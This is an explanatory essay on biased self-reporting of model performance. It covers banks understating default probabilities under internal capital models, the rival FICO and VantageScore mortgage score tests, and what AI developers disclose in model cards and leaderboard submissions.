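Capital rises fastest at low PDs. Each extra tenth of a percentage point adds about €1 million between a PD of 0.06% and one of 0.38%, but about €0.6 million between 0.38% and 0.54%. The same small reduction in estimated PD therefore saves a bank the most capital when it applies to the safest borrowers.

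To get a model approved, a German bank had to use it internally for at least three years and then persuade the supervisor that it was suitable. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. This resembles the middle view described earlier, in which an organisation makes its own choices and a regulator checks them.

### The same firm under two sets of rules

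German supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. During the changeover, a bank reported PDs to the supervisor both for loans with approved models and for loans whose models were still awaiting approval, but only the PDs from approved models determined its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used this delay as a natural experiment in a 2022 study in the *Journal of Finance*. They studied the 45 banks that had adopted the new approach, using data on loans of at least €1.5 million from the German central bank's credit register for 2008 to 2012.

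Their main test compares firms that had both kinds of loan in the same year. A PD describes the firm rather than the loan, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. Two banks lending to the same firm should therefore report similar PDs, whatever the terms of their loans. But PDs were 29% lower on loans where the PD determined required capital, or 22% lower after adjusting for differences between banks. Correcting the gap would raise the median PD from 0.38% to between 0.49% and 0.54%, and would raise required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. In a summary of an earlier version for the Cato Institute, the researchers also report that banks underestimated default by more on these loans than on other loans to the same firm.

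For the same firm in the same year, banks charged 1 to 2 percentage points more interest on the loans with the lower PDs. A bank that really thought a firm was safer would normally charge it less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the PDs because it comes from only 1,677 observations. The register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to work them out from repayments and the firms' accounts.

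The averages across all loans from the 45 banks show the same pattern:

| | PD determined capital | PD did not |
|---|---|---|
| Loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks slightly overestimated default when nothing immediate depended on their estimates. On the other loans, they underestimated it every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a recession and a recovery, so the financial crisis can't easily explain the error.

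Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. Most of the €34.7 billion difference comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. Banks reported an average PD of 0.06% for this group, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Sorting loans by reported PD exaggerates the error in the lowest group, because more of the loans whose PDs were too low by accident end up there. But accidental errors would roughly cancel out across all loans, and the errors in the reported PDs did not.

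The models used to determine capital were better than the others at distinguishing future defaulters from sound borrowers. So a supervisor who judged them only by AUC or the Gini coefficient would have rated them well, even though their estimated probabilities of default were too low on average.

### Other explanations for the German gap

The underestimates came mainly from new lending, where the supervisor had no earlier figure for comparison. Behn and colleagues compared loans by when banks had issued them, to test whether banks had sought approval first for their most optimistic models. If they had, the estimates would already have been too low before the new rules took effect, and the rules would not have lowered them. Among loans under the new approach, PDs underestimated default in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for those issued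 in the year before it. In 2010 the difference was about 1 point. PDs on existing loans did not fall significantly when the loans moved to the new approach.

A second explanation requires no manipulation. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a firm's PD at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. If the lowest estimate lets the first bank offer the best terms, that bank wins the customer, and only its estimate enters the register. Competition for customers would then select estimates that were too low, much as a provider selects its best test. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this "winner's curse", which fits the pattern in new loans. But it fits the interest rates poorly, because a bank that won customers by underestimating their risk should have charged them less.

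The size of the gap also varied with what a bank stood to gain. For the same firm in the same year, banks reported lower PDs if they had less capital or relied more heavily on income from lending. The researchers had made no prediction about bank size, but they found that larger banks understated PDs less than smaller ones. They conclude that banks "optimized" their capital requirements within the rules, and they don't allege fraud. A loan officer can lower a PD without falsifying anything by leaving a worrying conversation with a firm's manager out of the model's inputs.

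### Fifteen banks and the same loans

In a syndicated loan, several banks jointly lend to one borrower, so their estimates of that borrower's probability of default (PD) can be compared. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared them for 14,870 syndicated loans between 2010 and 2013, using PDs that 15 very large banks reported to US regulators. For each loan and quarter, it measured how far each bank's PD was from the median of the banks reporting on that loan. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

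Banks with less capital, as measured by the Tier 1 ratio, tended to report lower PDs. This ratio is a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, each multiplied by its risk weight). For each percentage point lower the ratio was, PDs were 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point. Even cutting a PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight of a typical loan in the study from 90% to 75%, which reduces the capital required by a sixth.

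The obvious rival explanation is that some banks are simply bolder. A bank that worries less about risk might choose to hold little capital and also honestly believe that its borrowers are safe. Plosser and Santos test this in several ways:

- They compare each bank with itself over time, which removes any attitude that stays constant. A bank's PDs still tended to be lower, relative to its peers', when its capital was lower.
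- They adjust for the riskiness of each bank's loans, as a sign of its appetite for risk. Banks with riskier loans actually reported more cautious PDs, and the link with capital remained.
- They separate private borrowers from public companies, whose finances are easier for outsiders to check. The link was stronger for private borrowers, where a bank has more discretion.
- They test how well PDs explain the interest rates that banks set. A bold bank should price loans according to its own bold estimates. At low-capital banks, PDs explained less of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that these banks had information they used for pricing and left out of their PDs.

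The first test can't rule out a change of attitude, such as new managers who take more risks and run down capital at the same time. The pricing test includes only eight banks because the other seven had too few suitable loans. Together, the tests make it unlikely that boldness explains the whole pattern, but Plosser and Santos still accept that it may explain part of it. Low PDs are unlikely to have caused the low capital ratios, since understating PDs raises a bank's Tier 1 ratio.

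Their study doesn't compare PDs with actual defaults, so it can't establish that the low estimates were wrong. The high-capital banks may have been too cautious. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their PDs didn't yet affect their required capital, though they could expect that to change. In the published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos again found lower estimates at banks with less capital.

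The German and American researchers drew different predictions from the curve that links PDs to capital. Behn and colleagues expected the most understatement for safe borrowers, because a small reduction there saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected more for risky borrowers, because a bank needs a larger reduction to save the same amount. Each team found what it predicted. The results may be compatible, since a 20% understatement is one percentage point on a PD of 5% but only 0.02 points on a PD of 0.1%. But if the theory can predict either result, neither supports it much, so the comparisons of the same firm and the same loan are better evidence of bias.

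Banks can also disagree about a loan's risk without trying to exploit the rules. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks assigned substantially different default probabilities to the same loans, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such differences to credit models and private information as well as to incentives, so a single low estimate is poor evidence of bias.

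### Why supervisors and penalties didn't stop it

Supervisors had approved every German model that determined capital, but they may have missed the problem partly because they examined models one at a time. Suppose a model gives 1,000 firms a PD of 0.75% and the true figure is 1%. The bank expects seven or eight defaults and gets ten. An accurate model would produce ten or more in about 22% of years by chance, so the bank would find nothing clearly wrong in its annual validation. If a supervisor pooled 100 such portfolios, it would see about 1,000 defaults where the banks had predicted 750, far too many to attribute to chance if the defaults were independent. Supervisors also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans, which would have given them another indication of how risky the banks considered those loans.

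How strictly a bank's models are checked also depends on the supervisor. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found that banks under the central supervisor had to increase their capital for loans to the same firm, relative to banks that stayed under local supervisors. Local supervisors had treated larger banks more favourably. A supervisor that gains nothing directly from a low PD may still be lenient with an important local bank. Closer checking also takes a lot of work. The central bank's review of internal models, launched in 2017, comprised more than 200 on-site examinations and involved about 100 staff.

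Penalties could in principle make banks report honestly without so much inspection. Sizova (2022), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, works out how large they would have to be. In her model, a bank reports its risk, holds capital accordingly and pays a penalty if its investment fails. Let ω be the true chance of failure, K the capital requirement and T the penalty, where K and T both depend on the risk the bank reports. K′ and T′ are the rates at which they change as reported risk rises. For a bank that cares only about its average payoff, honesty requires

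K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

What the bank saves by reporting slightly less risk must equal the resulting increase in the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 2%, a saving of 1 unit requires 50 units of extra penalty. Safe banks rarely fail, so deterring them from underreporting risk requires the steepest penalties.

Actual penalties are much milder. A bank that underreports its trading risk may have to hold up to a third more capital and revise its model. Sizova studied data from 2002 to 2019 on 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. After a 2013 change in US rules meant to capture trading risk better, underreporting rose by 50% while reported risk fell by 35%. She concludes that the penalties fail to deter misreporting, and notes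 that the latest international rules halve the extra capital charge.

Her evidence doesn't cover loans, but penalties for understating credit risk may well deter banks even less. A bank can compare its trading forecasts with results within days, whereas a loan may take years to go bad, and the people who estimated its PD may have left by then.

Supervisors could instead build the models themselves. Behn and colleagues expect that such models would be less biased but doubt that they would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to them. For example, if an official model ignored how much a firm depends on one customer, banks could lend more to firms that do and hold too little capital against those loans. An independent body would therefore have to keep retesting its own model on new loans. The researchers see more promise in simpler rules that leave banks less discretion.

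### A limit that doesn't depend on the model

The output floor is one such rule. It was agreed in 2017 as part of Basel III, the successor to Basel II. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give, however low the bank's own estimates are.

The German figures give a rough idea of the floor's effect. At a risk weight of 100%, the roughly €1,003 billion of unsecured lending in the study would require €80.2 billion of capital. The banks' PDs implied €45.6 billion, or 57% of that. A floor of 72.5% would have raised the requirement to €58.2 billion, closing a little over a third of the €34.7 billion gap. This calculation treats the loans as the only assets of a single bank and uses the old standard risk weights.

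The EU's 2024 amendments to its bank capital rules phase in the floor. It is 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, then rises each year to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans. A 55% floor would not have raised the German total. The UK's version is due to start on 1 January 2027.

The main advantage of an output floor is that nobody has to prove a bank's estimates are biased. But the floor applies equally to a bank whose borrowers really are very safe. If 0.06% of a bank's borrowers truly default each year, the formula requires €1.9 million of capital per €100 million of unsecured loans, while a full floor would require €5.8 million. Such a bank would have less reason to seek safe borrowers. A bank whose calculated requirement is above the floor can still reduce it by understating its PDs.

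### What US rules require of validation

Lenders also use models to decide who gets a loan. Under US fair-lending law, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, defines a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To meet this definition, the lender or its supplier must base the system on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, develop and validate it using accepted statistical methods, and periodically revalidate and adjust it to keep its predictive power. A lender that buys a score, such as one from FICO or VantageScore, must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough experience with them.

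Lenders don't need to pass this test to use a scoring system, but passing allows them to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, as long as the system doesn't count old age against anyone. The regulation requires a lender to validate its system but sets no standard for the result, such as a minimum Gini coefficient or a maximum error. It also requires the system to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts. A system could meet that condition without accounting for what a reliable applicant loses by being refused.

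The main US text on bank models in general is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace guidance from 2011. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened. If errors persistently fall outside the "established performance thresholds", which the bank sets itself, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. A bank that acts only when defaults exceed its forecast by 50% could keep a model that understates every probability of default by a quarter, because defaults would then exceed the forecast by only a third.

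The guidance's main safeguard is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get the model changed. These people can be bank employees. A separate validation team need not defend the developers' work, but its employer still benefits from low PD estimates. The guidance recognises that conflicts of interest can arise between teams, but holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises it. For models bought from a vendor, it recommends validation by the bank or an outside party, while acknowledging that the vendor may withhold the code and data.

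Regulators can't enforce SR 26-2. It states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they revised it in response to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They also argue that practices should fit each bank, because similar models can carry different risks at different banks.

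The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and legal compliance. The OCC describes this as part of updating and replacing older documents, and its only specific comments are that the 1997 bulletin predates the 2011 guidance and discusses credit score modelling. Regulation B still applies, but examiners no longer have that guidance.

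SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and AI models, except generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The regulators excluded these systems because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications has to determine appropriate controls through its general risk management. In April, the regulators said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

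## Rival mortgage credit scores and the tests each side chose

US lenders must do their own validation of any credit score they buy, but they have usually chosen the score by then, partly on the basis of the sellers' own tests. Mortgage lenders had little choice for nearly 30 years because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, required a score called Classic FICO, which runs from 300 to 850. They used it to help decide which loans to buy and what fee to charge on each. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), let lenders use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, instead. VantageScore belongs to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three credit bureaus that hold the data used to calculate both scores.

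Outsiders can check these scores more easily than they can check a bank's capital model, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish records of millions of past loans. Even so, each seller has produced a test in which its own score performs better.

### Three metrics for ranking borrowers

The dispute involves three metrics, all of which measure only how well a score ranks borrowers. Two of them are the Gini coefficient and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic. The K-S statistic is the widest gap, at any score, between the share of eventual defaulters at or below that score and the share of other borrowers at or below it. If 70% of defaulters but only 25% of other borrowers score 700 or less, and no other score gives a wider gap, K-S is 45.

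Bottom-decile capture is the share of all defaults that fall among the lowest-scoring tenth of loans. Random scoring would capture 10%.

Sellers usually quote the relative difference between two results, which they call lift. A score that captures 42% of defaults has a 5% lift over one that captures 40%, although the gap is only two percentage points. In a 2025 white paper, FICO puts the typical lift from one generation of credit score to the next at 2.5% to 5% in the lowest tenth, and calls a lift above 10% rare.

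### A claim of 49% more defaults

VantageScore's *Head-to-Head Comparison* (August 2025) reported that VantageScore 4.0 predicted up to 49% more defaults than Classic FICO in the period leading into the pandemic. Across all loan types, the figure was up to 13%. VantageScore did the analysis itself, using Fannie Mae's records of more than 20 million mortgages from 2013 to 2023.

In National Mortgage News' *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is*, researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, objected to two of VantageScore's choices. One was how it combined the scores from the three bureaus, which often differ because the bureaus hold different data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take the middle of three scores, or the lower of two. VantageScore used that method for Classic FICO but averaged the three scores for its own product. For a borrower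 with scores of 640, 700 and 710, the middle score is 700 and the average is 683. An average uses all three scores, so it may rank borrowers better regardless of which company's formula produced the scores.

AEI's other objection was to the sample. The 49% came from loans made in 2019 to borrowers whose Classic FICO score was 720 or less. Selecting borrowers by one score handicaps that score. To see why, suppose two equally good scores, A and B, each sort 400 borrowers into low and high:

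| Score A | Score B | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 100 | 12 |
| Low | High | 100 | 6 |
| High | Low | 100 | 6 |
| High | High | 100 | 2 |

The 200 borrowers with a low score on A account for 18 of the 26 defaults, and the 200 with a low score on B also account for 18. If a tester drops everyone with a high score on A, the remaining borrowers all have the same score on A, so A no longer distinguishes between them. B still places 12 of the 18 remaining defaults in its low group, so it now looks much better. Dropping everyone with a high score on B instead would make A look better by the same margin.

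Classic FICO scores still vary below 720, so the real handicap is smaller than in this example. But the cut also makes any lead look larger in relative terms. A six-point lead is a 16% lift over a Gini of 38.5%, and a 40% lift if the cut has reduced that Gini to 15%.

### AEI's rerun and VantageScore's reply

AEI reran the comparison on the full sample, using the same method to combine the bureaus' scores for both products.

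| Metric | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Bottom-decile capture | 32.0% | 32.9% |

Classic FICO also scored 5.4% higher on K-S. The differences are small. The Gini figures are equivalent to AUCs of about 0.693 for Classic FICO and 0.685 for VantageScore. VantageScore placed nine more of every 1,000 defaults in its riskiest tenth than Classic FICO did.

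Which score performed better therefore depended on the metric, and the right metric depends on what the score is used for. A lender that wants only to turn away the riskiest tenth of applicants would slightly prefer VantageScore. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set fees across the whole range of scores, so the Gini coefficient is more relevant to them.

The Urban Institute, another think tank, had reached a similar result in 2024. NTU's *On credit scores governments blunder taxpayers wonder* quotes the institute's conclusion that VantageScore was slightly better at finding high-risk borrowers among those with the lowest scores, but "the differences are small". Two days after the study appeared, VantageScore dismissed it as biased in *Missing the Mark* (2024).

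Responding to AEI in September, VantageScore (2025) argued that a stress test should focus on the borrowers most likely to default, and that its method of combining scores followed FHFA's new policy. It also pointed out that AEI's own rerun left it ahead in the riskiest tenth, and that a 3% lift could save billions of dollars across so many mortgages. It cited favourable research from banks and analysts, whose estimates varied widely. JPMorgan found that VantageScore captured 2% to 4% more delinquent loans, while Bloomberg Intelligence put its advantage at 15%.

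Testing a score on risky borrowers is reasonable, but VantageScore could have selected them without putting its rival at a disadvantage. For example, it could have taken borrowers with small deposits, or those who scored 720 or less on either product. The argument about FHFA's policy is also doubtful, because the actuarial firm Milliman still described the middle score as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's current method in August 2026.

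In October, VantageScore (2025) published a new comparison that used the middle score for both products but kept the 720 limit. VantageScore captured 8.1% more defaults in the riskiest tenth, and its Gini was 40.8% higher. Most of its advantage survived the change of method, which suggests that the choice of sample mattered more. Both figures describe the same loans, so a seller could truthfully advertise a lead of either 8% or 41%, although a 41% higher Gini does not mean that a score finds 41% more defaults.

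VantageScore also accused AEI of a conflict of interest. It alleged that FICO had sponsored AEI events and that FICO executives regularly spoke at them, and it called on AEI to disclose all its financial ties to FICO. It also questioned the researchers' statistical training and suggested that a rival scoring company might have done the analysis. Sponsorship would be a good reason to check AEI's work, but the 720 limit puts Classic FICO at a disadvantage whether or not FICO sponsored AEI.

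### FICO's own comparison

FICO's 2025 white paper promoted the company's newer score, FICO 10T. FICO took the credit files of people who had opened mortgages between April 2016 and April 2017 and weighted them to match the distribution of Classic FICO scores in Fannie Mae's records. The lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers included 51% of defaulters under FICO 10T and 43% under Classic FICO, an improvement of 18%. An outside study had found that VantageScore 4.0 improved on Classic FICO by 3.4%, so FICO concluded that its own improvement was five times as large. The two figures come from different sets of loans, so this was not a direct test of FICO 10T against VantageScore 4.0.

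The white paper also contains the best evidence on how much leaving low-scoring borrowers out of a sample affects the results. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally required a Classic FICO score of at least 620, so their records contain hardly any borrowers below that. When FICO weighted its own sample to reproduce this gap, the K-S lead of FICO 10T over Classic FICO nearly doubled, from 9.7% to 18.8%. FICO used this to argue that published comparisons had made VantageScore look better than it should. By the same reasoning, such comparisons also make FICO 10T look better than it should, and the 18% in FICO's headline comes from the weighted sample.

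### The test that neither seller designed

Congress had already arranged for a more independent test. A 2018 law requires Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to validate any credit score they demand from lenders, and FHFA's rule in the Federal Register (2019) sets out four phases:

1. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invite applications and publish their criteria, which FHFA must approve beforehand.
2. Developers apply and pay a fee, and the two companies check that each application is complete.
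3. In the credit score assessment, the companies test each score's accuracy, reliability and integrity on its own.
4. In the business assessment, each company examines how the score would work in its own systems and how it would affect fair lending, competition and the mortgage industry.

The companies then propose to approve or reject each score, and FHFA makes the decision. FHFA originally wanted to exclude any developer that shared an owner with its data supplier, which would have ruled out VantageScore. It dropped this condition because the law did not bar any score from consideration, but told the companies to consider ownership in the business assessment.

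The 2020 invitation named K-S, the Gini coefficient and bottom-decile lift as the metrics, so neither seller could pick one after seeing the results. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had some stake in the outcome, because they guarantee the loans they buy and lose money when a score fails to identify a risky borrower. They therefore have a reason to want an accurate score, but less reason to consider the losses of reliable borrowers who are turned down.

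Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested five scores. According to National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*, both companies suggested approving FICO 10T and rejecting the other four, including VantageScore 4.0. The article cites documents that the Housing Policy Council, an industry group, later obtained through a freedom of information request. FHFA overruled the companies in October 2022 and approved both FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0.

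FICO took the documents as proof that its score had won, but VantageScore called that a misrepresentation. The released pages are partly blacked out and do not show whether the companies rejected VantageScore for its accuracy or because using two scores would be difficult. The difficulty was certainly an issue, since the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024) describes concerns about the complexity of moving to several scores. It also reports FHFA's explanation that each approved score had met the minimum standard of accuracy.

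The inspector general took no position on the decision but found gaps in the record behind it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not told FHFA whether each score passed the business assessment. The law requires approved scores to be consistent with the companies' safe operation, but FHFA's staff had not written down an explicit conclusion that they were, and the inspectors had to infer it from interviews. An outsider would have had trouble finding out why FHFA disagreed with its testers.

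The product also changed after the test. FICO complains in its white paper that VantageScore removed medical debts from its calculation nearly two years after submitting the score for evaluation. FICO has an obvious interest in raising this, and the change may have made little difference to accuracy, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had tested a version that included those debts.

### What the 2026 data show

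Until last summer, outsiders could not compare FICO 10T with VantageScore on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's loans, because neither company had published any FICO 10T scores. FICO and VantageScore used other data instead. On 4 May 2026, Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, which FICO had commissioned, compared the two scores using a credit bureau's records. FICO 10T led by 7.4% on 2023 loans of the kind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FICO 10T Tops VantageScore 4.0 In New Mortgage Study*. The same day, VantageScore announced its own analysis, in which VantageScore 4.0 beat both FICO 10T and Classic FICO.

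Nunes (2026), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*, reports that the two companies released the missing scores on 1 July, for loans going back to 2013. A second study that FICO had commissioned from Milliman appeared six days later. Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana (2026), in *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power*, applied the three metrics from the 2020 invitation to 46 million mortgages. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* reports that FICO 10T beat VantageScore 4.0 on all three metrics in every year. Its K-S lead was about 5% outside the pandemic years and more than 8% on the newest loans.

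FICO paid for this study, but someone else had chosen the metrics six years earlier and anyone can download the data, so it was much harder to slant than either company's 2025 comparison. The missing borrowers below 620 probably don't explain the result either. They are missing because of their Classic FICO scores, which FICO 10T resembles more closely than VantageScore does, so their absence should lower FICO 10T's measured performance more.

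In August, Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2026), which named no sponsor, examined the data again. It counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years or had the loan modified because of financial trouble. FICO 10T placed 493,161 loans below 620, and 9.37% of them defaulted, or about 46,000. VantageScore placed 379,917 there, and 8.62% defaulted, or about 33,000. At that cut-off, FICO 10T therefore flagged more of the loans that defaulted, and a slightly larger share of the loans it flagged did so.

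Milliman also found that each score contained information the other lacked. Among borrowers with similar FICO 10T scores, those with higher VantageScores defaulted less often, and the same held with the scores swapped. A model using both scores should therefore predict default better than a model using only one, though neither seller has much reason to advertise this. The article is useful evidence, but Milliman was already involved in the dispute. It had worked for FICO twice that year on the same question, and the article relies on one of those commissioned studies for its statement that FICO 10T is statistically stronger.

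Testers also choose how to define default. During the pandemic, many borrowers stopped paying under official relief schemes, and some resumed later. VantageScore publicised what it called an independent study by the non-profit Prosperity Now, which found VantageScore 4.0 much better at predicting which of these borrowers would default once payments resumed. A tester who counts everyone who fell 90 days behind is testing how well the scores predict a different outcome.

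VantageScore's main objection to the July study, made in *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026), is that the data contain only borrowers who had a Classic FICO score and received a mortgage. VantageScore claims it can score 33 million more adults than FICO's models can, and estimates that nearly 5 million of them are creditworthy enough for a mortgage. A comparison of past loans can't measure or confirm that benefit, because these people are missing from the data and nobody knows how many of them would have repaid.

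### When lenders can choose the score for each loan

Two credit scores can cause trouble even if both are accurate, if lenders can choose between them for each loan. In 2022, FHFA planned to require lenders to submit both scores with every loan so that they could not choose. In 2025, it reversed this and allowed either. Sinnock (2026) reports in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* that since September 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also charged the same fee for a given score, whichever company produced it. A lender can now obtain both scores for a borrower and submit the higher one.

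The 400 borrowers in the earlier table show what happens next. If everyone uses score A, 4% of the high group and 9% of the low group default. If lenders submit the higher of the two scores, 300 borrowers count as high and only 100 as low:

| | Default rate, high group | Default rate, low group | Total defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A for everyone | 4% | 9% | 26 |
| Higher of A and B | 4.7% | 12% | 26 |

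The default rate rises in both groups, even though the borrowers and the total number of defaults are the same. Fees set for default rates of 4% and 9% would now cover only 21 of the 26 defaults, so the buyer of the loans would have to raise its fees, including for borrowers whose two scores are the same.

This is a form of adverse selection: the loans that benefit from a choice are riskier than they look. *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana, 2026) describes the same effect in the real market. Milliman's earlier work found that lender choice would raise default rates within score bands if pricing stayed the same, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would need higher fees and borrowers would pay higher mortgage rates. The 2026 report, whose summary names no sponsor, extends the analysis to a market with three scores.

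Lenders would often be able to choose between scores that put a loan in different fee bands. In the August data, only 51.8% of loans fell into the same band under FICO 10T and VantageScore, and 19.4% were two or more bands apart. The average scores were almost identical, at 763 and 765, so a lender would gain little by switching entirely from one to the other, but it would gain by choosing between them for each borrower. However, the rating agency KBRA found that VantageScore systematically scores borrowers higher than Classic FICO does.

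VantageScore calls the idea that competition leads to "gaming" a false theory, and argues that Congress has already decided in favour of competition. Competition does have benefits, since FICO's royalty for a mortgage score rose from about $0.60 in 2018 to $4.95 in 2025, while lenders had no alternative. Lenders that use one score for all their loans would also cause much less adverse selection than the example implies. But the arithmetic applies to any lender that picks the higher score, and VantageScore offers no default figures in its rebuttal to counter Milliman's findings.

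Letting lenders choose the score can also reduce what a provider gains from accuracy. If lenders prefer whichever score gets a borrower a lower fee, a provider can win business by scoring people generously, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the resulting losses.

VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to company figures reported by Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. FHFA also opened VantageScore to all approved lenders in September, instead of a limited group, so the rise doesn't establish that lenders are picking the higher score.

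On 24 November, FHFA set a target of September 2028 for the full introduction of FICO 10T, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026). It also plans to retire Classic FICO, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026). For now, lenders selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO. They are still waiting for FICO 10T, the one score that both companies reportedly recommended.

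## What AI developers choose to report in model cards

Anyone can rerun the credit score sellers' comparisons on the loan records that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish. Buyers of most other AI models have no such data, so they start from the developer's account of how well the model works. That account is often a model card, a document published with the model that describes its intended use, test results and limits.

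### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers, introduced the idea of publishing a one- or two-page document with each model. The developer would state its metrics, decision cut-off and test data, and explain why it chose each. It would also break the results down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them, because a model can work well for women in general and badly for darker-skinned women.

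For yes/no systems, Mitchell and colleagues recommended publishing four error rates, which together give the same information as sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values. The operator of a surveillance system may care most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. The team therefore wanted developers to state which errors they had tried hardest to avoid, and why. Ideally, an online card would have a slider for the cut-off. A hospital considering DERM could have used one to see how many more false alarms it would get for each extra cancer caught.

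The paper includes two sample cards. The first covers software that detects smiles in photographs. At a cut-off of 0.5, its four overall error rates were between 4% and 14%, but the breakdown by group showed that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men. The second covers software that detects abusive comments. It reports only a variant of AUC, measured on artificial sentences. The researchers had good reason to use these, since real abuse is aimed disproportionately at certain groups. But a website couldn't learn from this card how many harmless comments the software would flag.

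The model card template has no entry for an acceptance threshold. Mitchell and colleagues expected a developer to publish a card after a careful review had found that the model's likely benefits outweighed its risks. By then, the model would already have been judged good enough, and the template does not require the developer to explain that decision.

Developers choose everything that goes on a model card. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)". It says cards are unlikely to be standardised enough in the near term to prevent misleading reports of results, whether deliberate or not, and suggests adding outside audits.

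### What developers fill in

Most research on model cards uses Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) covers all 55,280 models on the site on 4 July 2022. Only 21,902 of them (40%) had a card with anything in it. The researchers read a random sample of 378 of these cards and found little information about metrics or the models' limitations.

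*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards from the same site. Evaluation and limitations were among the sections that developers most often left empty. The study also found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Developers therefore have some reason to write a card, but a card can attract users without reporting any unfavourable results.

Reporting looks better in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer and much smaller study that checked 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 kinds of information. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's answers. Reporting may have improved since 2022, but the samples are too different to establish that. The larger sample, of tens of thousands of cards, will include many hobby projects that hardly anyone uses. A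 card can also count as including metrics if it gives one flattering number without explaining why the developer chose it.

Empty sections in a model card are poor evidence of biased reporting, because a hobbyist who never fills in the evaluation section leaves out good results along with bad ones. To find out whether developers select favourable results, you need to know which tests they ran but didn't publish.

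### Twenty-seven private versions

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, members of the public compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Developers don't write the questions or count the votes, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of them could still choose favourable results by testing several versions of a model privately before release and withdrawing any scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4.

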